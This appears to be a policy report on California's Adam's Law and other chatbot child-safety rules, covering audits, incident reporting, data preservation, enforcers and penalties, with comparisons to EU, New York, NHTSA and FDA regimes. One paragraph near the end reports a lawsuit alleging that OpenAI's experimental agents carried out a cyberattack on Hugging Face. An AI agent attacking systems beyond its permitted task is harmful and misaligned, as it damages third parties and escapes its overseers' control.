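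1. The regulator assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke. The engineers' measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than from better auditors.

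Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most. Audits can therefore reduce harm, but in Gujarat this required a regulator that acted on the worst readings.

The lesson about incentives applies well to chatbots, because operators in California have the same power over their auditors that the factories had. The size of the effect does not carry over, because smoke has a legal limit and an engineer can measure it again, whereas "reasonable measures" against flattery have no agreed unit. The trial also tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve alone.

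Random assignment would be harder for chatbots. Hundreds of factories needed a routine measurement, but only a small number of large operators will need a child safety audit before 2032. Few firms may have the skills to do one, and some of those may already sell consulting or software to the operators. A regulator could still assign auditors from a short list of qualified firms that have no conflicts of interest, and pay them with a fee charged to operators.

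AI regulators could more easily copy the practice of repeating a sample of the auditor's work. Suppose an auditor grades 100 test conversations and wrongly passes ten of them. A regulator that regrades 20 of the conversations at random has about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of those errors. It should regrade the saved transcripts instead of running the conversations again, because a chatbot may answer the same message differently the second time. Regulators can do this only if auditors are required to test the product and keep the transcripts.

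### What the auditor can examine

Adam's Law guarantees access only to documents. The table shows what an auditor could learn from other kinds of access.

| Access | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The operator's rules, test results and staffing | Whether the product matches them |
| Consumer app | How the chatbot treats realistic test accounts | How often it fails with real users |
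| Conversation records | What happened to real users, including crises the detector missed | Why the model failed |
| The model itself | Hidden weaknesses, and how training caused them | How the finished app affects people |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Access to the internals helps them search for failures more efficiently, and records of how the company trained the model show them where to look. The paper suggests that companies can protect their secrets by letting auditors work on site or through a secure connection.

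The argument for giving auditors access to a model's internals is strongest for rare or hidden dangers. For checking how a companion chatbot treats children day to day, conversation records are probably more useful, because the harm appears in the conversations. Many operators also rent their model from another company and could not show an auditor its internals even if the law required it.

The auditor should choose which conversations to read. If the operator chooses, it can leave out the failures its detector missed, perhaps without meaning to, by supplying only the conversations the detector flagged. *Doing Audits Right?*, by Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), makes a similar case for audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. It proposes that auditors draw samples of content suited to each risk and assess them against the law.

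Children's conversations are very private, so auditors' access to them needs limits. The safety exception in the data rules of Adam's Law probably lets operators share these conversations with an auditor. The on-site restrictions that operators may impose to protect trade secrets would also protect children's privacy. The auditor could read transcripts on the operator's premises, with names removed, and take away only its findings.

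Access to the consumer app is much simpler, since anyone can open an account. But the operator may recognise the auditor's accounts and treat them differently. A law could let auditors create test accounts without identifying them to the operator, and forbid the operator from suspending those accounts for breaking its terms of use. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general asked AI companies to give academics and campaigners similar freedom. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they wanted companies to allow outside evaluation before release, without retaliating against evaluators or controlling what they publish.

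### Whose standard the auditor applies

An auditor needs a standard to identify a failure. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist, but it provides no guidance for other cases. There is no accepted standard for how often a chatbot may flatter a child or encourage her to skip a meal, so the auditor will probably fall back on the operator's own policies. An operator with modest policies could then receive a better report than one that set demanding goals and missed some of them.

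New York City tried a fixed measure in Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring and promotion tools. The law, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the share of candidates the tool selects in each sex and racial group, then divides each group's share by the highest share. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.6.

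This makes audits comparable and fairly cheap, but they cover only one kind of harm. They do not check for discrimination by age or disability, or whether the tool chooses good employees. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

A single ratio would suit chatbots even less, because encouraging self-harm, simulating romance and discouraging breaks are separate problems. But a regulator can prescribe a calculation without deciding what result is acceptable, as the city did. California could require auditors to report failure rates on a common set of test conversations, so that the public could compare products before anyone agreed on an acceptable rate.

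The EU's Digital Services Act leaves much more to judgement. The largest platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year, and the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on whether the company met its duties. The European Commission's detailed rules require companies to give the auditor the benchmarks they use to judge their own compliance. These benchmarks are useful, but they also encourage the auditor to start from the company's view of what the law requires.

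Before the first reports appeared, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that large accounting firms would shape the new audit market and that their standard procedures would crowd out more ambitious ways of testing algorithms. Such firms did win some of the most important contracts. EY audited Google and Meta, and KPMG audited TikTok.

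The published reports give the warning some support. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group found that Google's own assessment did not explain how anyone had checked YouTube's safeguards against heavy use, and the audit of Google did not explain this either. Yearly audits also did not prevent the lack of progress on scam advertisements that the Commission describes in its preliminary findings against Meta.

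These criticisms of individual audits don't measure what audits achieve. There was no comparable group of unaudited platforms, and companies might have done even less if they hadn't expected an audit. Still, this evidence is the closest to California's situation, because it involves some of the same companies and auditors chosen in the same way. European auditors have broader rights, including access to all relevant data and to the company's premises. If they often accept that a safeguard exists without asking whether it works, Californian auditors with access only to documents are unlikely to do better.

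A legislature could require the auditor to give an opinion on whether each main safeguard reduced failures, and to include the numbers that support it. If the operator has no such numbers, the auditor would have to report that the safeguard is unproven.

### Who sees the report

The EU requires companies to publish their audit reports, with redactions for confidential information. In California, the public will see only a high-level summary written by the operator. The attorney general also starts with a summary and can obtain the full report only with "cause," which the law does not define. A complaint or a news story would probably be enough. But if the attorney general has only the summary, the operator controls the information that could establish cause. An officer attests to the summary's accuracy, but not under penalty of perjury.

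Companies have a fair argument for some secrecy. The Chamber warned that publishing safety assessments would discourage candour, because companies will write less if they expect their words to appear in a lawsuit. Users could also learn from a full report how to get around a safeguard. Neither concern justifies keeping the report from the attorney general, who already has to treat it as confidential. Sending it automatically, as in the June version, would cost operators almost nothing.

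Publishing audits also lets outsiders see whether companies carry them out at all. Local Law 144 requires employers to post a summary of the bias audit on their websites. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these summaries as a job applicant would. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice the law requires for candidates.

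These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do. The researchers call the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell a violation from an exemption. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8; a ratio below that is commonly treated as a sign of possible discrimination. Employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them or stopped using the tool.

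New York City did little to check whether companies were complying with Local Law 144. The Office of the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints about the tools the law covers, and the city's 311 line misdirected three-quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made on the subject. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

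Adam's Law similarly lets an operator decide, without reporting it, that its product is not a companion chatbot, that its revenue is too low or that an update adds no risk. But this problem should be smaller than in New York City, where thousands of employers may use hiring tools that applicants never see. Only a limited number of large companies offer chatbots to Californian children, and their products are easy to find. The attorney general could write to each company before January 2029 and ask for either an audit summary or the reason there will not be one.

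## Collecting incident reports and public data

Under Adam's Law, large operators need a routine audit only every two years, and smaller ones need none before 2032. A chatbot can hurt many people before an audit takes place, but an incident report, a record of harm or near-harm linked to a product, can alert the operator or a regulator within days.

### What three laws require

A reporting rule must specify what counts as an incident, who reports it, to whom, how fast, with what evidence, and what the public sees. The table compares the reporting section of SB 243 (which Adam's Law leaves in force), the complaint channels in Adam's Law, and Article 73 of the EU's AI Act.

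| | SB 243 | Adam's Law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | A crisis referral to a user of any age | A child safety risk, or any complaint about a companion chatbot | Death, serious harm to health and some other grave harms |
| Who reports | Operator | Members of the public | Provider of a high-risk system |
| Deadline | Yearly from 1 July 2027 | None | Usually 15 days, or 10 for a death |
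| Recipient | State Office of Suicide Prevention | Operator from July 2027; attorney general by January 2028 | National regulator |
| Evidence | Number of referrals and a description of protocols | Not specified | Provider must investigate and preserve evidence of the cause |
| Published | Data from the reports | Nothing required | No individual reports required |

Neither California law requires an operator to tell the state that a child died or was seriously hurt after using its chatbot. The attorney general would have to learn of the death from a parent, a journalist or a lawsuit. The text on GovBuddy also doesn't require an operator to answer the complaints it receives, investigate them or pass them on.

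The European reporting duty covers deaths but probably doesn't apply to most companion chatbots, because it is limited to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many AI tools for hiring, education and medicine. A chatbot isn't in that category merely because people confide in it. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, but a small app maker that pays to use such a model doesn't have to.

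The reporting duty in Article 73 also depends on causation. In most cases a provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, a suspicion is enough. Chatbot operators often dispute causation, as OpenAI does in the Raine case, so a similar rule for chatbots could let them delay reports of serious injuries. A legislature could avoid this by requiring a report whenever an operator learns that a user died or was seriously injured within, say, 30 days of a conversation about self-harm. The report would not be an admission that the chatbot was responsible.

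### Why raw counts mislead

OpenAI's figure of more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 is hard to interpret. Rijo points out that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many concerned threats against specific people, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI also did not say how many users or conversations it had checked.

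OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories, one about the Brazilian farmer who denies planning to kill his son and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Two cases cannot show how many of the 200 referrals were justified.

Suppose 400 users of a chatbot are planning violence in a given quarter. The operator finds 100 of them and mistakenly refers another 100 people who are harmless, for a total of 200 referrals. If the total doubles in the next quarter, at least three explanations are possible:

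| | Dangerous users | Correct referrals | Mistaken referrals | Total referrals | Dangerous users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 400 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Next quarter, if detection improves | 400 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Next quarter, if danger doubles | 800 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Next quarter, if staff refer weaker cases | 400 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 300 |

If an operator reports more incidents because its detection improved, the public is safer, but a newspaper could present the higher total as evidence that the chatbot had become more dangerous. An operator that feared such coverage would have a reason to search less thoroughly for incidents.

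The operator can't count the dangerous users it misses, and a random sample would help little. If the product had 100 million users, reviewers would have to check about 250,000 of them to find one of the 400. A better method is to run the old detection software alongside the new version for a quarter, on the same conversations and with the same referral threshold. If the old software would still have led to only 200 referrals, improved detection explains the increase.

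To make referral figures comparable, a law could require operators to publish:

- the number of active users and conversations, by country and age group;
- how many people the software flagged, how many of those cases staff reviewed and how many people the operator referred;
- whether a second message to the police about the same person counts as a new referral;
- the date and estimated effect of any change to the software or the threshold;
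- how many referrals the police considered credible, where they tell the operator.

OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). It will cover July to December 2026, with updates every six months, but Rijo found no commitment to particular measures. OpenAI already publishes how many government requests for user data it received, how many led it to disclose data and how many accounts were affected. It could publish similar figures for the referrals it makes to the authorities.

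The measured growth in incidents can depend heavily on the unit counted, as it does in OpenAI's reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. American companies must send such reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. OpenAI's reports rose 79-fold, from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025, while the images and other pieces of content in them rose 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559. The company may file several reports about one user or one image, and it also counts supplementary reports.

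OpenAI linked a sharp rise in its child exploitation reports in 2025 to greater review capacity, new ways to upload images and growth in users, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026. These figures do not show whether exploitation became more common among OpenAI's users.

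SB 243 will produce a similar problem because it requires operators to report how many times they issued a crisis referral, rather than how many people received one. In the test by Nepal and colleagues, one model usually repeated its referral through ten refusals, while another almost always stopped after one. If every repeat counts, the first model's operator could report about ten times as many referrals as the second's for the same users.

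An operator may not include its number of users in the report, even as a total that identifies nobody, because the chaptered text from the California Legislature limits the report to the referral count and the operator's protocols. The operator could publish that number elsewhere, but the legislature should amend the section to require it. Otherwise, the state's website will show an app with 10,000 users beside one with hundreds of millions, without the user numbers needed to compare their referral rates.

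### What crash reports achieved

NHTSA, the US federal road safety regulator, has collected crash reports on automated vehicles since June 2021. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, whatever caused the crash. They must report the most severe crashes within five days and the others monthly.

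The order requires companies to report crashes of vehicles that drive themselves, such as Waymo's robotaxis, even if the only harm is property damage above a threshold. For driver assistance systems, where a person must keep watching the road, companies must report a crash only if someone is killed or taken to hospital, an air bag goes off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user is hit.

Before the order, the regulator learned about crashes mainly from news stories, complaints and voluntary contact with companies. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) counted 130 crashes of vehicles with self-driving systems in a little over ten months. One incident report revealed a crash by a Pony.ai prototype, which led the company to recall the software. The regulator then asked whether the repair was good enough. Most of the 130 crashes injured nobody, so the regulator might never have learned of many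 of them without the order.

The reports are much less useful for comparing companies, because the order doesn't require them to submit mileage. In that first period, Waymo reported 62 crashes and Cruise reported 23. But Waymo drove about 2.3 million miles in California in 2021 and Cruise about 0.9 million, so their crash rates may have been similar. This comparison is rough because the crashes and the miles cover different periods and places.

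A company that monitors its vehicles closely can also look worse than one that doesn't. NHTSA warns that many driver-assistance systems record or transmit little data, and their manufacturers may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts them. Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal add in a letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it. Similarly, a chatbot operator won't see a user's suicide in its own data and may see only that the user stopped logging in.

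Some reports have arrived too late to serve as a warning. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla, which had submitted several reports months after the crashes. At the time, the order generally required reports within one or five days of a company learning of a crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem, according to Claims Journal.

Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential, including the description of what happened. The senators complained that Tesla was the only company that regularly did this. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that an investigation had identified three more deaths in the redacted records. A regulator may have good reason to hide a victim's name, but hiding the whole description prevents outsiders from noticing that several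 crashes share a cause.

Crash reports miss dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after robotaxis drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, though no collisions were reported. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo said it had fully installed the new software.

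Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed motorway lanes or failed to stay stopped when police signalled (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). These cases are a good reason to collect near-misses and to keep collecting them after a repair. For a chatbot, a near-miss could be a conversation in which it gave a child instructions for self-harm that she did not follow. The operator can fix that failure without proof that it caused an injury.

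The senators want NHTSA to make companies report mileage, fleet size, road types and operating conditions, along with traffic violations and other incidents that don't involve a crash. They quote NHTSA's view that the order is an early-warning system, not designed to compare companies. That is a reasonable defence of the original design, since a single good report can expose a defect. But companies also use their own statistics to advertise safety, and the regulator can't check those claims without knowing how far the vehicles drove.

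### What medical-device reports achieved

Manufacturers of medical devices, including devices that use AI, must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. They must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. They usually have 30 days to report. Hospitals have reporting duties too, so the FDA doesn't depend only on manufacturers.

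Many of the reports lack the information needed to assess the AI. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports about devices that used AI. They judged that AI may have contributed to 108 of the events, and could not tell in another 148. A doctor who sees a wrong reading may not know whether the software, the sensor or a colleague was at fault. Reports to NCMEC have a similar gap, since NCMEC labels material as AI-generated far more often than the companies that send it do.

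Incident forms that cover only malfunctions can miss problems with how people use a product. In *More than algorithms* (2023), Lyell, Wang and colleagues analysed 266 events involving devices that used machine learning. Most involved a problem with the device, often with the data it received. Problems with how people used the device were much rarer, but about four times as likely to cause harm. A chatbot incident report should therefore include the user's messages and how long the conversation lasted, as well as the reply that seems to have gone wrong.

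Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury involving a navigation system for sinus surgery before its maker added AI, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events afterwards. The reports were unconfirmed, and the number of operations could also have grown, so the increase doesn't show that AI made the surgery more dangerous. But the regulator has a good reason to ask how many operations surgeons performed with each version.

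*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The study does not show how many began with an incident report, but it supports close monitoring in a product's first year, when an annual report like the one in SB 243 could arrive too late.

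### Preserving conversations for families

Adam's Law requires an operator to keep a child's conversations for at least three years, in a usable, exportable form, if they indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. The duty applies if the operator has notified a parent of an imminent threat, or if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations" with the chatbot.

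Under this wording, an operator that responds to an imminent threat by connecting the child to a helpline, without notifying a parent, appears to have no duty to keep any records at that point. If it learns two months later that the child has died, the duty begins, but the conversations may already be gone. OpenAI, for example, normally removes a chat from its systems within 30 days of a user deleting it. A better rule would require preservation as soon as the operator identifies an imminent threat, however it responds.

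The phrase "based on" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the operator learned of the harm from the conversations, or that the conversations caused the harm. Under the second reading, an operator that denies responsibility could argue that it does not "know" of any harm the conversations caused, and so need not preserve evidence that might prove it wrong.

A family may be unable to get a transcript even if it has been preserved. Adam's Law gives parents no new right to a child's data. They can still request a minor child's data under California's general privacy law, but that law doesn't clearly cover a child who has died, and it exempts many small businesses. Without access to the data, a family may have to sue before it can learn whether it has grounds for a lawsuit.

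Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in 2017 after viewing large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm on social media. Her family waited years for the companies' data before her inquest in 2022. Britain's Online Safety Act now lets a coroner investigating a child's death ask Ofcom to obtain information from the services the child used.

A coroner can also protect what a dead child said in confidence. If parents automatically got access to their child's conversations, a violent father could receive the transcript in which his daughter described being hit. A legislature could let parents request the conversations directly, but require a coroner or judge to read them first if the operator finds signs of abuse or the child had asked for privacy.

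### The privacy cost

Stored conversations about self-harm are among the most sensitive records a company can hold, and hackers can steal them or governments can demand them. Requests to OpenAI for the content of users' accounts rose from 75 in the second half of 2025 to 146 in the first half of 2026. Those numbers are tiny for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but people may confide less if they expect their conversations to be kept permanently.

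Adam's Law sets a minimum period for keeping these records but no maximum. An operator may not delete a child's account while it is linked to a preserved record. If a 15-year-old recovers from a crisis and asks the company at 17 to erase the conversations, the company may have to refuse. The law's restrictions on using children's data offer some protection, but they don't require the operator to store these transcripts separately or limit which staff can read them. A legislature could add both safeguards and require deletion after three years unless a lawsuit or investigation is under way.

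### Access for researchers

Researchers need access to conversations to see how a chatbot's replies change over a long exchange or which users it fails most often, because published totals can't show either. An earlier version of Adam's Law would have given qualified researchers anonymised, aggregated data from the audits, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the final law gives them no data. Even the earlier version would not have let them study individual conversations. Donated transcripts, such as those Chu and colleagues used, are only a partial substitute.

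The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by letting researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines, under Article 40, to study the risks these services pose to society. The researchers must explain why they need the data and how they will protect it. ChatGPT's designation under the Act could let them study its conversations, if the right to request data extends beyond its web searches.

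Removing names would not make those conversations anonymous. A teenager may mention her school, her illness and her best friend in one message, and together those details could identify her. Researchers could instead analyse transcripts on a secure computer that the operator or a regulator controls, and take away only statistics about groups large enough to hide any individual. They would still have to read some messages to check their software, so an ethics board should approve each project and limit how many messages researchers may read. Operators should not be able to veto a project because its findings might embarrass them.

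## Choosing who enforces, with what penalties and remedies

An incident report can reveal that a chatbot is breaking the law, but someone then needs the power, staff and a reason to act on it. Adam's Law relies on lawsuits by public prosecutors and, for some violations, by injured children and their parents. Britain and the EU rely on regulators that can fine a company without suing it first.

### Five kinds of enforcer

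| Enforcer | Main powers | Speed | Record on chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | Demand documents; sue for penalties and court orders | Almost three years from suit to settlement with Meta | Suits against OpenAI and Character.AI |
| Specialist regulators | Demand information; order changes; impose fines | Five months for one British fine, two years for one EU fine | EU investigation of Grok |
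| Data-protection authorities | Stop a company from using personal data; impose fines | An early order, then a fine two years later | Fine on Replika's maker |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Demand information; sue, with limited power to fine first offenders | Almost four years for a similar study of social media | Inquiry into companion chatbots |
| Injured users | Sue for damages; obtain internal documents | 15 months from suit to settlement for Megan Garcia | Settlements with Character.AI and Google |

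State attorneys general have brought most of the public cases. They can use consumer laws that already apply to almost every business and can pool their staff. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by nearly every state by agreeing to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Thirty-three states had sued Meta in federal court in October 2023, so children waited almost three years for those measures.

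An attorney general's lawyers also handle fraud, pollution and many other matters. In November 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, created an AI unit called ASSET, led by Cristy Phillips. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will help enforce both of the state's chatbot laws, lead enforcement of a separate law on advanced AI models, and provide technical expertise for other investigations. It also covers privacy, cybersecurity and online scams. Its staff will therefore have to split their time between chatbots and this other work, and the unit's value will depend on how many people it can hire.

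California's Adam's Law lets the attorney general, district attorneys and some county and city lawyers sue. Local offices keep the penalties they win, and those won by the attorney general go into a special enforcement fund, according to the chaptered text on GovBuddy. This pays for more enforcement, but it also gives an office a reason to pursue a rich company before a small and more dangerous one. Among these prosecutors, the law expressly lets only the attorney general ask for an order to change the product.

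A specialist regulator can hire engineers and test products before anybody complains. Ofcom has several hundred people working on online safety. It opened an investigation into AVS Group, which ran 18 pornography sites, in July 2025 and fined the company £1 million that December for inadequate age checks. The European Commission took two years to issue its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025. But setting up such a system is slow. The child-safety duties in Britain's Online Safety Act took effect almost two years after the Act passed, once Ofcom had written detailed codes. An American state without such an agency can start sooner by creating a technical unit inside the attorney general's office.

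Data-protection authorities can act early because nearly every chatbot processes personal data. Italy's authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop using Italian users' data in February 2023. The authority later fined Luka €5 million on grounds that included weak age checks, an insufficient legal basis for using people's data and poor explanations of that use, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. But data law is poorly suited to dealing with a chatbot that handles personal data lawfully but encourages a user to starve herself.

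The FTC, which had about 1,300 staff in 2024, enforces US consumer protection and competition law. In September 2025 it ordered companies including Google, Character.AI, Meta, Snapchat and OpenAI to explain how they make money from engagement, test for harm after release and protect children, as Kelley Drye's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* describes. Such orders gather information and do not accuse anyone. The FTC sent similar orders to social media companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024.

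The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice unless the company has broken a specific rule, such as the one on young children's data. Mills reports that three organisations sent the FTC a complaint in January 2025 alleging that Luka used fake testimonials and manipulative sales tactics. The FTC does not have to act on such complaints.

### The cases so far

None of the main cases in this table rests on a chatbot statute.

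| Case | Legal basis | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight states against OpenAI, 14 October 2026 | Consumer protection and public nuisance | Pending in state courts |
| Florida against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, 1 June 2026 | Consumer protection, negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance | Back in state court after a dispute over where to hear it |
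| Texas against OpenAI and Altman, October 2026 | Consumer protection | Pending |
| Kentucky against Character.AI's maker and founders, 8 January 2026 | Consumer protection and data privacy | No known ruling; company in bankruptcy |
| Pennsylvania against Character.AI's maker, 1 May 2026 | Medical licensing | No known ruling; company in bankruptcy |
| Families against Character.AI and Google | Mainly product liability and negligence | Settled in January 2026 |
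| Italy's data protection authority against Luka | EU data-protection law | €5 million fine in 2025 |

No penalty under a chatbot statute had become public by early December 2026, when New York's AI companion law had been in force for 13 months and California's SB 243 for 11. California had none partly because SB 243 relies mainly on private suits and sets no civil penalty for prosecutors to seek.

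The eight states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and imitate compassion, and that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. In *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. They also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can make them safe, which goes far beyond protecting users.

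According to Levy, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has safeguards for teenagers, that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. Some teenagers could still be using it heavily. If 5 percent spent three hours a day on it and the rest spent about six minutes, the average would be roughly 15 minutes.

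Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman contains ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, plus the profits OpenAI made from the alleged conduct (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). It also asks for an order that would keep ChatGPT from minors and stop OpenAI from developing models without outside guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). In mid-September, Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge had returned the case to state court, so the choice of court was unsettled for the suit's first three and a half months. Texas's suit alleges that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

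Kentucky describes its case against Character.AI's maker as the first American regulatory suit against a chatbot company (Swift, 2026, *Kentucky suit against Character.AI is first state-level case over chatbots in US*). The state alleges that the company marketed the app as safe for young people while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material. It treats chatbots modelled on characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street* as evidence that the company set out to attract children (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows*).

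The consumer laws behind these suits protect adults, whom most of the new chatbot duties leave out, and apply to conduct from before those duties began. But a state that alleges deception has to compare what the company told the public with what the product did, so a company can answer the charge by toning down its advertising without changing the chatbot. Under Adam's Law, a prosecutor would only need to show, for instance, that an operator negligently left memory switched on for children whose parents had not allowed it.

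Public nuisance is a less certain theory. It traditionally covers conduct that interferes with public health or safety, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. States have used it against opioid makers with mixed results. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it would not extend nuisance law to the sale of a lawful product.

Pennsylvania took a narrower route, accusing Character.AI's maker of letting a chatbot practise medicine without a licence and asking a court to stop it immediately, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026). The law firm Dechert says the case concerns "Emilie", a user-created character that allegedly claimed to have practised psychiatry for seven years and offered to assess patients. The state may be able to win without proving that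 Emilie harmed anyone, but it will have to show that a company can practise medicine through a character written by a user.

In November 2026, California also sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law and for public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a cyberattack by OpenAI's experimental agents on the AI company Hugging Face, so the case is about security and public safety. A ruling could still affect how far those two legal theories apply to AI companies.

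### What a penalty can add up to

The maximum penalty depends on what the law counts. Suppose two companies each negligently break the same rule for a year. One runs a small companion app, has $5 million in yearly revenue and affects 10,000 children. The other has $20 billion in yearly revenue and affects one million children. The Kentucky row instead assumes a wilful violation and that a court counts one violation per child.

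| Law | Maximum penalty | Small app | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law | $5,000 per affected child | $50 million | $5 billion |
| New York's 2025 companion law | $15,000 a day | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Kentucky's consumer law | $2,000 per wilful violation | $20 million | $2 billion |
| EU Digital Services Act | 6 percent of worldwide yearly revenue | $300,000 | $1.2 billion |

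The figures for Adam's Law would triple for an intentional violation, which raises the maximum to $15,000 per child. New York's penalty could ruin the small app, but the large company earns that much in about two and a half hours. The European maximum equals about 22 days of revenue for either company, although the Act may not cover the small app.

The EU's AI Act caps fines using both a fixed sum and a percentage of a company's worldwide revenue. The caps are €15 million or 3 percent for breaking the duty to disclose that users are talking to AI, and €35 million or 7 percent for a prohibited manipulative practice. Large companies face whichever amount is higher, and small and medium-sized firms whichever is lower, which avoids the worst of New York's problem.

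Adam's Law doubles the rates in California's earlier law on the design of children's online services, which set maximums of $2,500 and $7,500 per affected child, according to the text on FindLaw. Neither amount in Adam's Law is a minimum, so a judge could award far less. Italy, for example, fined Luka a quarter of the €20 million that EU data law allowed.

Adam's Law also leaves "affected child" undefined. If an operator fails to impose the two-hour daily limit, the phrase could cover every child with an account or only those who chatted for more than two hours. It is even less clear which children a missing risk assessment affects. A legislature could settle this by counting every child who used the product during the violation and letting the court reduce the total if most of them faced little danger.

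New York's S9051B may be easier to enforce than Adam's Law, because a prosecutor with a transcript of a chatbot flattering a child would not also have to prove that the operator's precautions were unreasonable. Easier proof makes a penalty more likely, which can matter as much for deterrence as the size of the penalty.

### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic logic in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the chance of a penalty, *p*, multiplied by the size of the penalty, *F*, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule, *G*:

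*p* × *F* > *G*

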